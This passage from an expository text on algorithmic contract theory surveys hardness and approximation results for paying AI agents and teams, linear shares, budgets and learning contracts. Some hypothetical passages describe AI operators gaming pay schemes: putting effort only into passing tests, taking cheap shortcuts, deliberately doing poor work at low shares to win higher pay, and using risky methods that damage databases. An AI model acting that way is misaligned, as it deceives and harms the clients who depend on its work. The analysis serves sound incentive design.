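| Additive | exact optimum | exact optimum | any fraction below 1 (FPTAS) |
| Gross substitutes | exact optimum | exact optimum | a constant fraction |
| Submodular | no constant fraction | more than 70%; fractions close to 1 even with demand queries | a constant fraction |
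| XOS | at most about 1/√n | more than about 1/n^(1/6); fractions close to 1 even with demand queries | 1/n, or a constant fraction with demand queries |
| Subadditive | at most about 1/√n | more than about 1/√n even with demand queries | 1/n |
| Supermodular | exact optimum | any constant fraction, even with demand queries | no general guarantee |

Splitting a job among separate agents makes the contract harder to find when their contributions are additive, gross substitutes or supermodular. When the contributions are submodular, splitting the job makes a guarantee easier to get, because the principal can compute how much it would earn from any team.

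### Additive contributions

The principal has at most n shares to compare when there is one operator and contributions are additive. If it uses separate agents instead, it can hire any combination of them, and Dütting and colleagues prove in their 2022 paper that finding the best combination is NP-hard. Their proof uses PARTITION, the problem of splitting a list of whole numbers into two groups with equal sums.

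To turn a list into a job, we divide each number by the list's total. An agent with the resulting number v adds v to the success probability and costs v², so it needs a share of v²/v = v. If the numbers in a team add up to x, the principal pays out a share of x and earns (1 − x)x, which reaches its maximum of 0.25 at x = 0.5.

The list 1, 2, 3, 4 gives agents worth 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The agents worth 0.1 and 0.4 add up to 0.5, so the principal can earn 0.25. The list 1, 1, 3 gives agents worth 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. No team adds up to 0.5, so the principal can earn at most 0.24. An algorithm that always found the best team would therefore solve PARTITION.

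The two payoffs are very close, and near-optimal teams are easy to find. With n agents, the approximation scheme rounds each contribution down to a multiple of a small unit, which is a fraction ε/n of the largest contribution in the best team. The algorithm tries each agent in turn as the one with that largest contribution. In each trial, it builds up teams one agent at a time and records, for each possible total of the rounded contributions, the team with the smallest sum of shares. Rounding loses at most a fraction ε of the optimum. For 20 agents and an error of 1%, each trial checks about 40,000 totals, which takes a computer very little time.

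### An algorithm that puts a price on each agent

When contributions overlap, Dütting and colleagues' algorithm still guarantees a constant fraction of the optimum. It chooses agents by comparing what each adds with a price. That price has to be much higher than the agent's cost, because an agent who adds barely more than it costs needs a share of the reward close to 1, and the principal can give such a share to at most one agent.

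The proof sketch assumes that the algorithm is given f*, the success probability of the best team, and that no single agent contributes much of f*. The sketch has three steps.

1. Give each agent i a price of ½√(cᵢf*) and find the team that maximises its success probability minus its prices, which takes one demand query.
2. Remove agents from this team until its success probability is between f*/64 and f*/32.
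3. Offer each remaining agent the smallest share that makes it work.

If f* is 0.64, an agent that costs 0.0001 has a price of 0.004, so it has to add forty times its cost to be worth including.

The prices are still low enough for the first step to find a good team. In the best team, the shares add up to at most 1 and the marginal contributions add up to at most f*. The square roots of the members' costs therefore add up to at most √f*, so their prices add up to at most f*/2. This means the best team is worth at least f*/2 after subtracting prices, and the team from the first step is worth at least as much after subtracting its own.

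But that team may be much larger than the best one, and its shares could add up to more than the whole reward, so the second step removes agents. Each member of the first team contributes at least its price, because otherwise dropping it would have been better. Dütting and colleagues prove that the algorithm can choose whom to remove so that each remaining agent still contributes at least half its price, or ¼√(cᵢf*).

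Call the remaining team U and agent i's contribution to it mᵢ. Then mᵢ² is at least cᵢf*/16, which is at least 2cᵢf(U) because f(U) is at most f*/32. The agent's share cᵢ/mᵢ is therefore at most mᵢ/(2f(U)). The contributions add up to at most f(U), so the shares add up to at most one half. The success probability f(U) is at least f*/64 and the principal keeps at least half of it, so the principal earns at least f*/128. The best contract can't earn more than f*, so the algorithm gets at least 1/128 of the optimum.

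The full proof removes the two assumptions by trying many guesses for f* and comparing the results with the best single agent. Its guarantee approaches 1/258. For submodular functions, an approximate demand query that uses only value queries is enough, though the constant is somewhat smaller.

If the best contract would earn a firm $12,800, a guarantee of 1/128 ensures $100. That is too little to be useful by itself, but much of the loss comes from the proof method. With diminishing returns, for instance, removing agents never lowers what the others contribute, so under the same two assumptions the second step could stop at about f*/8. The same argument would then guarantee about 1/16. The guaranteed fraction also doesn't shrink as the team grows. And since g is easy to compute, a principal can compare the algorithm's team with any others it is considering and hire the best.

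### Limits on approximation for overlapping work

Ezra and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm with value queries can guarantee more than 70% of the optimum for submodular teams. Their proof reuses the covering problem about test suites, but with a separate agent running each suite at the same cost. Overlap lowers the success probability and raises the shares, so the payoff of the team that the algorithm returns shows whether some team catches every flaw without overlap. The principal can compute this payoff, so the proof doesn't need the extra audit step used for one operator.

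Both papers on teams by Dütting and colleagues show that demand queries don't allow an approximation scheme either. Their proof uses a hidden team made up of about a fifth of the agents. Any team of that size can have the same success probability, but members of the hidden team contribute more at the margin and therefore need smaller shares. The principal keeps about 0.79 with the hidden team and at most about 0.75 with a team that includes few of its members. Finding the hidden team takes exponentially many queries, but missing it reduces the principal's payoff by only about 5%, and the proof rules out only guarantees above roughly 97%.

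The best possible guarantee for submodular teams with value queries is between a fraction of 1% and 70%. This range is so wide that the theorems are little help in predicting how well a practical method would do. Feldman lists it as an open question whether gross substitutes teams allow an approximation scheme.

For XOS teams of n agents, Ezra and colleagues show that polynomially many value queries can't guarantee more than a fraction 4/n^(1/6). This fraction exceeds 1 for teams of fewer than 4,096 agents, so the bound rules out nothing for them. Even for a million agents it is 40%.

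Subadditive teams have a stronger limit of about 20/√n of the optimum, which is 20% for 10,000 agents. The principal can always get at least 1/n of the optimum by hiring the best single agent. The functions used to prove the 20/√n limit are nearly submodular. For 10,000 agents, their success probabilities differ from those of a submodular function by less than 3%, yet the constant guarantee no longer holds.

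Small differences in f matter this much because each agent's share depends on its marginal contribution, and a small change in f can change that contribution by a large proportion. This is also a problem for anyone who estimates f by running AI agents. After a thousand runs with a team and a thousand without one of its members, the typical error in the estimate of that member's contribution is about 2.2 percentage points when the success probability is near one half. If the member adds 2 points, the estimate could easily be zero or negative, and the principal would have no sound basis for setting its share.

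### Work whose parts depend on each other

Supermodular success functions make the contract problem easy for one operator, but they are the hardest class for a team. Feldman reports a proof by Deo-Campo Vuong and colleagues that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any constant fraction of the optimum, even with demand queries. It is also impossible to get within a small absolute amount ε of the optimum in time polynomial in 1/ε. The principal needs a group whose members make each other much more productive, and the value of adding one agent depends on who is already in the group.

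However, the best contract is easy to compute for some of the most natural jobs of this kind. In a 2006 model by Babaioff, Feldman and Nisan, each agent has its own task and is more likely to succeed if it makes an effort. Ezra and colleagues report that a polynomial-time algorithm finds the best contract when the whole job succeeds only if every task does. A pipeline of AI agents in which each stage needs the one before it fits this description fairly well. The hardness result is more relevant when the principal must choose a team from a large pool of agents with irregular dependencies between them.

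These results compare an algorithm with the best equilibrium of the best contract, so they leave out the risk that nobody works. Feldman reports that privately telling each agent when to work, perhaps at random, gains the principal nothing for supermodular teams whose members only choose whether to work, and at most a constant factor for submodular and XOS teams.

### Agents who each choose among several steps

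Real agents usually decide how to work as well as whether to work. *Multi-Agent Combinatorial Contracts* combines the two problems by letting each agent take any of the steps in its own set. This creates a new problem, because an agent may do less when another agent does less, even with diminishing returns.

In the paper's example, one agent chooses between two steps, which could be a quick fix that costs 0.1 and a careful fix that costs 0.24. Alone, they succeed with probabilities 0.4375 and 0.75. A second agent can run a check at almost no cost, which raises these probabilities to 0.5625 and 1. With the check, the careful fix costs 0.14 more than the quick one and adds 0.4375 to the probability of success, so the first agent will choose it for a share of 0.14/0.4375 = 0.32, and the principal keeps almost 0.68. If the second agent stops checking, the careful fix adds only 0.3125. The first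 agent would then need a share of 0.448 to choose it, so at 0.32 it switches to the quick fix.

A principal who removes one agent from a team therefore can't assume that the others will act as they did before. The algorithm for agents who either work or don't relies on that assumption when it removes agents from a submodular team.

Dütting and colleagues avoid the problem by requiring only subset stability, which is weaker than equilibrium. A choice of steps is subset-stable if no agent gains by dropping some of its own steps, though an agent might gain by adding steps or switching to others. Subset stability still holds when the principal removes steps, which makes it easier to work with.

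Their doubling lemma connects such a choice to what the agents will do. Suppose a choice S is subset-stable under some contract, and the principal doubles every share and adds a tiny amount. Then, if f is submodular, every equilibrium of the new contract has a success probability of at least f(S)/2.

In any equilibrium of the doubled contract, an agent may leave out some of its steps from S. Since the agent chooses not to take them, they must cost at least twice its old share of what they would add. Under the old contract the agent was willing to take them, so they cost at most its old share of what they added in S. The missing steps would therefore add at most half of what they added in S. With diminishing returns, the sum of these gains over all agents is at most f(S)/2, so the equilibrium falls short of f(S) by at most that much. *Equal-Pay Contracts* (2026) proves a version without the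 tiny addition, for cases in which agents with a share of zero take no steps.

If the original shares total a quarter of the reward, the doubled shares total about half, and the principal keeps the rest. Since the success probability is at least f(S)/2, the principal earns roughly f(S)/4 or more.

The algorithm looks for a subset-stable choice of this kind, using prices based on the square root of each agent's total cost. It also uses demand queries to find a near-optimal share for hiring only one agent, then keeps the better of the two contracts. For submodular functions, this guarantees the principal a constant fraction of the optimum, whichever equilibrium the agents reach.

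The guarantee depends on diminishing returns. In the database example, doubling both shares to 0.5 would give the agents the whole reward, and it would still be an equilibrium for neither to work.

In general, when actions are hidden, the best contract for one agent with m steps earns at least 1/2ᵐ of the job's value after costs. In the same paper, Dütting and colleagues raise this guarantee to 1/m for subadditive functions, and show that it also holds for the best equilibrium of a team with m steps in total. For ten overlapping steps, the guarantee is therefore a tenth instead of less than a thousandth.

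### Adding a budget

In the results so far, the principal could promise the agents any share of the reward. *One Action Too Many* (Feldman, Gal-Tzur and colleagues, 2025) studies a principal who may promise them at most a fraction B of the reward in total. Its example is a startup that pays its engineers in equity but must keep some for investors.

Budgets are common when people delegate to AI systems. A firm may cap what it spends on agents for each job, and a client may let an orchestrating agent hire others only up to a fixed limit. The client's limit is a sensible safeguard when an AI system spends someone else's money, but it counts as a budget in this sense only if the orchestrating agent is trying to earn the most for its client. If the agent keeps whatever it doesn't pay out, the client's payment is its reward, and it faces the problem without a budget.

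Feldman, Gal-Tzur and colleagues prove that for submodular functions with any budget B between 0 and 1, no algorithm that makes polynomially many value and demand queries can guarantee any positive fraction of the optimum, even one that shrinks as the team grows. The proof needs only one agent with a choice of two steps, while each of the others either works or doesn't. The result doesn't depend on whether P = NP, because that many queries don't provide enough information.

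In a small version of the construction, the reward is 1 and the budget for payments is 0.5. The main agent can do a proper repair, which costs it just under 0.25 and succeeds with probability 0.5, or take a shortcut, which costs 0.00075 and succeeds with probability 0.002. Ten helpers can each add 0.001 to the probability of success, up to a limit, and will work for a millionth of the reward. Even if the main agent is offered the whole budget, it earns an average of 0.00025 after costs from the shortcut and almost nothing from the repair, so it takes the shortcut.

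But when one particular group of five helpers works and the others don't, the shortcut adds only 0.0015, which no longer covers its cost, so the main agent does the repair. The principal then earns about 0.25, compared with less than 0.01 under any other contract within the budget. With ten helpers, the principal could try all 252 groups of five, but with 100 helpers there are about 10²⁹ groups of fifty, and the principal would learn almost nothing from the queries about which one is right.

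The construction depends on a completely strict budget. With the numbers above, a share of 0.501 would make the main agent do the repair without any helpers, and the principal would earn 0.2495. A person who sets a budget could often allow such a small overrun, but software that enforces a spending limit might not. The agent also has to respond to tiny differences in pay, since on a job worth $1,000 it gains only about 25 cents by taking the shortcut.

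The impossibility requires a budget, an agent with more than one step to choose from, and a success function that is submodular but not gross substitutes. If any one of these is missing, an algorithm can guarantee a constant fraction of the optimum. Feldman and colleagues prove that under gross substitutes, an agent never does less when the others do less, which rules out the trick with the hidden helpers. Value queries are enough for gross substitutes, and there is an FPTAS for additive functions. With a budget, though, these guarantees hold only for some equilibrium of the contract, so the principal also has to get the agents to settle on that one.

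## Theory of simple contracts: what paying a fixed share gives up

Paying a fixed share doesn't avoid the hardness results when a job either succeeds or fails, because the best contract for such a job is already a fixed share. The right share can still be hard to find, even though it is only a single number between 0 and 1 in the theorems about one operator, and one such number for each agent in those about teams.

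A fixed share earns the client less than the best contract only when a failed job is still worth something or when a job has more than two possible results. Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen (2018), in *Simple versus Optimal Contracts*, give an example of the first case. Suppose an operator can run automatic corrections on a client's data at no cost, producing a file worth $1,000, or clean the data carefully at a cost of $1,333, producing a file worth $3,000. The client must offer a share of 2/3 to make careful cleaning worthwhile for the operator, and then keeps $1,000, no more than it would get by paying nothing. A bonus of $1,333 for the better file leaves the client $1,667. The client can get the same result with a fixed share by applying it only to the value that careful work adds, since 2/3 of the extra $2,000 is also $1,333.

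### Results that come in grades

When work can have three or more results, this repair may not be enough. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) gives an example that could describe building a sales dashboard. The dashboard is worth nothing if it doesn't run, $1,000 if it runs slowly and $7,000 if it runs well. A quick build costs the operator $1,000, and the dashboard is equally likely to run slowly or well. A careful build costs $2,000, and the dashboard runs well five times out of six and slowly otherwise.

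With a share of 1/4 the operator does the quick build, and with a share of 1/2 it does the careful one. The principal keeps $3,000 on average either way. If the principal instead pays $3,000 only when the dashboard runs well, the operator is just willing to do the careful build, and the principal keeps $3,500 on average. The fixed share does worse because it also pays the operator for slow dashboards, which a quick build is three times as likely to produce as a careful one.

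The best contract can also reward an operator for making its work worse. In another example from *Simple versus Optimal Contracts*, the six possible results are worth 1, 1.1, 4.9, 5, 5.1 and 5.2, and the best contract pays about 0, 0, 0.15, 3.93, 2.04 and 0 for them. An operator about to deliver the best result would gain by damaging its work until it was worth only 5. In theory, this contract earns the principal 2.95. The best fixed share is zero, which earns 2.01, and the best share of the improvement over the worst result earns 2.31. Either way, the principal gives up at least a fifth of the theoretical payoff to avoid rewarding sabotage.

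### How much a fixed share can lose

Dütting and colleagues prove that the best fixed share earns at least 1/N of what the best contract of any form earns, where N is the number of different options the operator would choose across all possible shares.

The proof uses the fact that, at each critical value, the operator is indifferent between its old choice and its new one. Any increase in the job's value after costs therefore goes to the principal, whose payoff at that share is at least as large as the increase. In the three-step job, the value after costs rises by 0.2 with the tests, 0.1 with the documentation and 0.1 with the review, and the principal's payoffs at the three critical values are 0.20, 0.25 and 0.20. The increases add up to the job's full value after costs, which no contract can exceed. With N critical values, at least one of the principal's payoffs is therefore at least 1/N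 of that total.

For an operator who can combine n steps, N can be as large as 2ⁿ − 1, so the theorem may guarantee the principal almost nothing, but the guarantee is much better for many kinds of job. The principal's payoff from a fixed share depends only on the average value of each set of steps, so results proved for success-or-failure jobs also hold for jobs with many possible results. If the steps are additive or supermodular, there are at most n critical values and the guarantee is 1/n. *Multi-Agent Combinatorial Contracts* gives the same guarantee for subadditive functions, which covers overlapping steps. For twenty steps of any of these kinds, a fixed share therefore earns at least 5% of the best contract's payoff. The exponential bound matters only for jobs that mix overlap with dependence.

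Another guarantee depends on the range of possible values. If that range contains n doublings, the best fixed share earns at least 1/(2n) of the optimum. For example, if every option is worth between $1,000 and just under $16,000 on average, the range contains four doublings, so the best fixed share earns at least an eighth of the optimum. A similar bound holds for the range of costs, with 1/(4n) in place of 1/(2n).

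The worst cases need extreme numbers. In one example, the operator has three options, whose results are worth 1, 100 and 10,000 to the principal and which cost the operator 0, 98.01 and 9,997.02. Under any fixed share, the principal earns at most 1. A contract that pays 9,997.02 for the best result and nothing for the others earns the principal 2.98. But the best option costs the operator more than 99.9% of what its result is worth, and the principal can tell from the result exactly which option the operator chose.

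A version in which the operator's choice stays hidden needs only three possible results. The best option occasionally produces a result that no other option can, and the principal pays a bonus for it. If that result appears once in a million jobs and the work costs $10,000, the bonus is $10 billion. Few principals could credibly promise that much, and a cap on payments would rule it out. Dütting and colleagues show that contracts in which a better result never pays less can lose almost as much as fixed shares.

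### Many parts checked separately

Clients can often check a large piece of AI work part by part. For example, if an operator converts thirty modules of a program to a new language, the client can see which modules pass their tests. There are more than a billion possible patterns of passes and failures, and a contract could set a different payment for each.

Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen (2020) prove in *The Complexity of Contracts* that finding the best contract for a job of this kind is NP-hard, even if the operator has only three options. In their setting, the operator chooses from a list of options, such as different AI models, and each option gives every part its own independent chance of success. The value of the work is the sum of the values of the parts that succeed.

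The hard part is finding the pattern of passes and failures that best identifies the work the client wants. With one alternative to rule out, an algorithm can take the modules one at a time and check whether a pass or a failure is better evidence of that work. With two alternatives, the pattern has to be unlikely under a mixture of both, and the best choice of pass or failure for one module depends on the choices for the others. The best contract also needs to pay for only a few patterns, at most two when the operator has three options, so the client could end up paying for two patterns out of a billion.

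A fixed share avoids this problem. The principal needs only each option's cost and average value, and a polynomial-time algorithm finds the best share. *Hiring for An Uncertain Task* (2024) reports a similar contrast for principals who choose both the payments and what to tell the agent about the job. In that setting, computing the best general contracts is NP-hard, while linear contracts have an FPTAS. So a simple contract makes the computation easier when there are many possible results, but not when there are many ways for the operator to combine steps.

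Dütting and colleagues also consider an operator who follows the principal's recommendation unless an alternative would earn it more than a small extra amount δ. For such an operator and any fixed number of options, an algorithm finds a contract that earns the principal at least as much as the best ordinary contract, in time polynomial in the number of parts and 1/δ.

Operators probably wouldn't be this tolerant. Part of the paper's motivation is that people sometimes give an employer more effort than the pay requires. In their 2024 survey, by contrast, Dütting and colleagues suggest that programmed agents may show "hyper-rationality". An operator with thousands of jobs a day has good reason to pursue a gain of a few cents on each. It may miss small gains because it can't measure them, but then it could err in either direction, so the principal can't assume that it will follow the recommendation.

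With few options, the principal doesn't really need a tolerant operator. It can take the contract designed for one, multiply every payment by 1 − √δ, and add a fixed share √δ of the reward. An operator then departs from the recommendation either for a very small gain or because the alternative is also good for the principal. Suppose no option is worth more than $10,000 on average and δ corresponds to $1. The principal cuts the payments by 1%, adds 1% of the reward, and earns at least 99% of what it would have earned with the tolerant operator, minus $99. The $99 matters only if the principal's profit is small.

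These methods stop working when the list of options is long. Dütting and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any constant fraction of the optimum. Even if the operator ignores gains of up to 1/400 of the largest average reward, guaranteeing more than 65% of the optimum is NP-hard.

The proof uses logical formulas with a yes-or-no variable for each part and a clause for each lazy option. If some assignment satisfies every clause, a lazy operator can never produce the matching pattern of results, so the client can pay only for that pattern and keep the job's full value. If every assignment leaves nearly an eighth of the clauses unsatisfied, lazy operators produce each pattern almost as often as diligent ones do, so no pattern is good evidence of effort. Finding a good contract would therefore show whether the formula has a solution. The contract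 in the first case is hardly practical, because a diligent operator produces the paid pattern with probability 1/2ᵐ for m parts. With thirty parts, the payment would be about a billion times the cost of the work.

The problem becomes easy again when the operator is much more tolerant. For any fixed tolerance δ, a polynomial-time algorithm finds a fixed share that earns the principal a constant fraction of the job's full value after costs. The fraction depends on δ but not on the number of options.

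### Options the principal doesn't know about

So far the principal has known everything the operator could do. This is rarely true of AI work, because an operator can switch models, reuse old output or find a shortcut that nobody anticipated. In 2015 the economist Gabriel Carroll studied the case where the principal knows only some of the operator's options and the operator may have any others as well. He proved that no contract guarantees the principal more in the worst case than the best fixed share does.

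Suppose the principal knows of one method, which produces work worth R on average and costs the operator c. With a share α, the operator can earn αR − c by using it. It will switch to another method only if that earns at least as much, so the work from the other method must be worth at least R − c/α. The principal is therefore sure of

(1 − α)(R − c/α),

which is highest when α = √(c/R).

Suppose the known method produces work worth $10,000 and costs the operator $900. A share of 0.09 just covers that cost, and the principal keeps $9,100 if the operator has no other method. But this share doesn't protect the principal if the operator does have another method. The operator makes no profit from the known method, so it might prefer a free shortcut that produces almost nothing. The formula gives a share of 0.3. The operator then earns $2,100 from the known method, so any method it prefers must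 produce work worth at least $7,000, of which the principal keeps at least $4,900. If the operator uses the known method after all, this protection costs the principal $2,100 compared with the 0.09 share.

Other contracts can break the link between the operator's pay and the principal's profit. Suppose the principal pays a flat $3,000 for any work worth at least $4,000. The known method still nets the operator $2,100 if its work always meets this standard, but a free shortcut that produces work worth exactly $4,000 nets $3,000. The operator would take the shortcut, and the principal would keep $1,000. Carroll's proof shows that for every other contract, some set of extra options leaves the principal with no more than a fixed share would guarantee.

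The argument fits AI agents in that unexpected methods are a real risk, but two of its assumptions fit them less well. It assumes that the principal pays on the true value of the work, so it gives no protection against an agent that makes poor work look valuable. It also assumes that the work can't do harm. Suppose a risky method costs nothing and is equally likely to produce work worth $15,000 or cause $20,000 of damage. With a share of 0.3 and no penalty for damage, the operator prefers this method to the known one because it earns $2,250 on average, while the principal loses an average of $4,750. A principal who lets an AI agent change live databases needs liability terms or restricted permissions as well as a fixed share.

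Dütting and colleagues prove a related result for a principal who knows each option's cost and average value but not how outcomes vary around that average. A firm that has seen only average benchmark scores might be in this position. A fixed share earns the principal the same amount for every pattern of variation. Other contracts can do worse, because the variation may fall on outcomes for which they pay too much. In their 2021 paper, Dütting and colleagues extended this result to operators who combine steps.

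Whether a fixed share is the best contract depends on what the principal doesn't know, however. *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts* considers a principal who wants to guarantee that the operator chooses one particular option, such as the best language model. The principal knows how the results vary under each option, but knows only an upper limit on how much the options' costs differ. The best contract then corresponds to a statistical test of whether the operator chose that option, and it need not be a fixed share.

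A principal may also have a fair idea of how likely each type of operator is. *Approximate Optimality of Linear Contracts* (2022) notes that fixed shares are often suboptimal in models that assume this knowledge. Carroll's result is strongest for a principal who cares about the worst case or can't put sensible probabilities on what an operator might try.

### Effort on things nobody measures

All these results assume that the principal can measure what it wants. In a 1991 paper, Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom studied agents with several tasks, only some of which the principal can measure. If a contract pays for those tasks, the agent shifts effort to them from the others. For example, teachers whose pay depends on test scores may neglect whatever the tests leave out. Holmström and Milgrom showed that a flat wage can be better in such cases than any payment for measured results.

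The same thing could happen with a coding agent. Suppose a client buys a fixed amount of computation and can check that the operator used it, but not what for. If the operator divides it between passing the tests and keeping the code easy to maintain, the patch passes with probability 0.8 and saves the client $300 in later maintenance. If the operator uses it all on the tests, the patch passes with probability 0.9 but saves nothing later. A passing patch is worth $1,000, so the first choice is worth $1,100 to the client and the second $900. Under a flat fee, the operator has no reason to refuse to divide the computation as the client asks. Even a 1% share of the value of a passing patch would make the operator use it all on the tests, and the client would lose $200 and pay the bonus too.

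This objection is to the measure rather than to the fixed share. If the share applied to the whole $1,100, the operator would earn more by dividing the computation as the client wants. The client could get closer to such a contract by holding back part of the payment until it knows the maintenance costs, though by then other people's changes to the code will have affected those costs. Dütting and colleagues suggest paying a marketing agent according to profit or audience engagement instead of tokens. Engagement is quick to measure, but an agent can raise it with content that harms the brand. Profit is closer to what the client wants, though it takes longer to observe and depends on many things besides the agent's work.

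Part of Holmström and Milgrom's answer was to divide jobs so that one agent does the work that is easy to measure and another does the rest for flat pay. A client could pay one operator for passing tests and pay another a flat fee to review the code, with the power to reject it. The client would then have to make sure the reviewer does its job, which is a smaller version of the original problem.

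Flat pay also relies on the agent doing some good work without a reward. Holmström and Milgrom assumed that people would, and many do. But an operator that pays for its own computation saves money with every step it skips. Flat pay is therefore risky unless the client covers the computation or can check how much the operator used. This makes the objection a good reason to keep payments for partial measures small, but a weaker reason to drop them.

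### Finding a good share by trial

A principal can offer several shares, observe the results and keep the one that earns the most, without computing the best share. This works because raising the share by ε above the best one never lowers the average value of the operator's work, so the principal loses at most ε as a fraction of the reward. In the three-step job, offering 0.55 instead of 0.5 lowers the principal's payoff from 0.25 to 0.225. But an offer just below 0.5 makes the operator drop the documentation search, and the payoff falls to about 0.15.

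A grid of shares spaced 0.01 apart therefore always contains one that gives the principal within 0.01 of its best payoff. That gap is at most 2% of the payoff if the best share is 0.5, but it could be the whole payoff if the best share is 0.99. The hard jobs of Ezra and colleagues have shares such as 0.9999, which fall between the last two points of the grid.

A principal who expects this can space the grid so that its own share falls by 10% from each point to the next, from 1 to 0.9, 0.81 and so on. It then loses at most 10% of its payoff, and about 130 points are enough to bring its share down to one in a million. This doesn't contradict the hardness theorems, because the principal still needs to know how the operator responds at each point. In a trial, the operator works out its own response and the principal only has to observe the results.

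The trials can be expensive. Testing twenty shares on a thousand jobs each takes 20,000 jobs and still gives only estimates. The operator also has to behave consistently. If it changes models halfway, the early results are out of date, and if it knows that its responses will set future pay, it may do poor work at low shares to get a higher one.

More complicated contracts are much harder to learn than a fixed share. Dütting and colleagues describe results by Banghua Zhu and others on a principal who faces a series of operators and adjusts its contract from job to job. Leaving out constants throughout, the average loss per job with a fixed share, compared with the best share, is roughly one over the cube root of the number of jobs, or 0.1 after a thousand jobs and 0.01 after a million. With separate payments for ten different results, no algorithm can bring the loss below about 0.3 after a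 million jobs in the worst case. That worst case requires the operator to have a very large number of options, as an operator who can combine steps may well have.

Part of the difference is that overshooting the best share is safe, but changing several payments at once can make the operator switch to something much worse. The best general contracts also depend on the exact probabilities of rare results. Dütting and colleagues prove in *The Complexity of Contracts* that a principal who can only sample results can't expect to find a near-optimal contract without strong assumptions, such as that no possible result is extremely rare.

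A principal might instead study a sample of operators in detail and choose the share that would have worked best for them. Feldman notes that the number of critical values determines how large this sample must be, and a standard counting argument suggests that the size grows only with the logarithm of that number. The choice of share can overfit a sample of k operators only if moving the share from 0 to 1 produces about 2ᵏ different patterns of high and low payoffs. If each operator has at most N critical values, moving the share produces only on the order of kN patterns, so k can't be much larger than the logarithm of N.

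Twenty overlapping steps can have about a million critical values, compared with at most twenty for additive steps, but learning requires only about five times as many samples. An exponential number of critical values is therefore a much smaller problem for learning than for an algorithm that has to list them. The principal still has to work out how each sampled operator would respond to each share, which can be NP-hard when steps overlap.

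### Cheaper contract drafting

Simple contracts are also easier to write than complicated ones, though AI could make this advantage less important. *AI and the law* (2024) describes a buyer of a used van who could ask a lawyer to cover every possible fault. Each extra clause prevents fewer disputes than the last and costs more to foresee and write, so the buyer stops before the contract is complete.

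*Will AI Agents Make The Perfect Contract?* (Rinehart, 2025) discusses a paper by Roberto Corrao, Joel Flynn and Karthik Sastry that separates the cost of drafting a contract from the cost of proving later that someone broke it. They find that even tiny drafting costs make a coarse contract best, while the costs of proof do not. Adding an eleventh grade of performance to a contract with ten requires rules that separate it from each of the others. The number of distinctions therefore grows with the square of the number of grades, while each new grade improves the outcome in only a narrow range of cases.

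Rinehart reasons that contracts should become more detailed because language models can draft clauses very cheaply. On Corrao, Flynn and Sastry's account, contracts would still be incomplete, because any remaining drafting cost is enough to keep them coarse. Rinehart also doubts that logs from AI systems would meet legal standards of proof, and notes that American rules against practising law without a licence may prevent AI agents from drafting contracts for their users.

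Making contracts easier to draft removes only one of the reasons for paying a fixed share. A language model could write a contract with a separate payment for each of a thousand results, but someone would still have to choose those payments. That requires good estimates of how likely each result is under each of the operator's options, including options the principal has never heard of. A fixed share was already easy to write because it needs no grades of performance.

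## Theory of computing power: stronger principals and stronger agents

A principal with more computing power could overcome some of the obstacles in these theorems but not others. NP-hardness is a limit on time. In the subset-sum job, the principal knows what every step costs and contributes, so a fast enough computer could find the best share, and if P = NP there would be a polynomial-time method. A query lower bound is the number of questions the principal must ask about the success function to have enough information to identify the best contract. The bound allows unlimited computation between questions, so it holds even if P = NP.

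A principal that has a complete formula for the success probability is limited only by computing time, while one that can learn the probabilities only by asking about one set of steps after another is also limited by how many answers it can get.

### Many contracts with the same payoff

The hard part of the subset-sum job was working out the operator's best response, and a demand query gives the principal that response. But Dütting, Feldman, Gal-Tzur and Rubinstein proved that finding the exact best share for one operator can still take exponentially many demand queries when steps overlap. *Approximating Combinatorial Contracts with Arbitrary Costs* continues their research.

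The proof uses jobs in which the principal earns the same amount at every critical value. In a two-step example, step A costs 0.2 and step B costs 0.4.

| Share α | Steps the operator takes | Success probability | Principal's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.500 | A | 0.400 | 0.20 |
| 0.707 | B | 0.683 | 0.20 |
| 0.787 | A and B | 0.937 | 0.20 |

Now suppose that B alone succeeds slightly more often, with probability 0.703. The operator then switches to B at a share of 0.66, where the principal earns 0.24. If any other set had a small increase in its success probability instead, that set's share would be the best one for the principal.

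With n steps, the costs are 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, so every set of steps has a different total cost, and the operator chooses each set in turn as its share rises. One set has a tiny bonus, and the principal knows everything about the job except which set that is. A value query reveals the bonus only if the principal queries that set, so the principal has to check at least a quarter of the sets on average, or about 262,000 for twenty steps.

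A demand query compares all the sets at once, but it gives the principal no more information than value queries about a short list of sets would. At any given prices, very few sets come close to the best, and the bonus is too small to lift any other set to the top. The principal can list the close sets without making any queries. The proof shows that the list has at most 2(n + 1)(n + 2) sets, which is 924 for twenty steps.

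Dividing one number by the other gives at least 284 demand queries on average for twenty steps and about 80 million for forty, so the theorem is no obstacle for a job with twenty steps. For larger jobs the search becomes infeasible, but the principal also has less to gain from it, because the advantage of the hidden contract shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. A principal who offered any of the other critical values would earn almost as much.

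The same researchers also proved a version of this result for communication. Suppose the firm knows how success depends on the steps, and the operator knows what every combination of steps costs. Both are honest, have unlimited computing power, and can exchange any messages they like. If the costs add up, the operator can send n numbers, one for each step, and the firm can work out the rest. But if the steps also interact in what they cost, for example because several use the same test environment, there may be no short message that describes the costs. The researchers added one more step to jobs of the equal-payoff kind and showed that finding the exact best share can then take an exponential amount of communication, even if the two sides are completely open with each other.

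### Near-optimal shares from a few best responses

A principal who can get the operator's best responses needs very few of them to find a nearly optimal share. The principal searches the grid on which its own share falls by 10% at each step. Nobody knows in advance how far down the grid must go, so the algorithm in *Approximating Combinatorial Contracts with Arbitrary Costs* first narrows the range.

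The algorithm first determines what the operator would do if it received the whole reward, which gives the job's full value after costs, W. If the success function is subadditive, the best contract earns the principal between W/n and W. The success probability under that contract is between one and n times that of the most useful single step it includes. The principal doesn't know which step that is, so the algorithm tries all n. The principal's share is its payoff divided by the success probability, so each guess limits that share to a range whose top is at most n² times its bottom.

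In the three-step job, the full value after costs is 0.4. Suppose the algorithm guesses that the tests, which add 0.3, are the most useful step in the best contract. The principal's share must then be at least 0.4/(9 × 0.3) = 0.148, so the algorithm tries shares of 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on down to that point. When the principal's share reaches 0.478, the operator's share is 0.522, which is enough to get the tests and the documentation search done. The principal earns 0.239, or 96% of the optimum.

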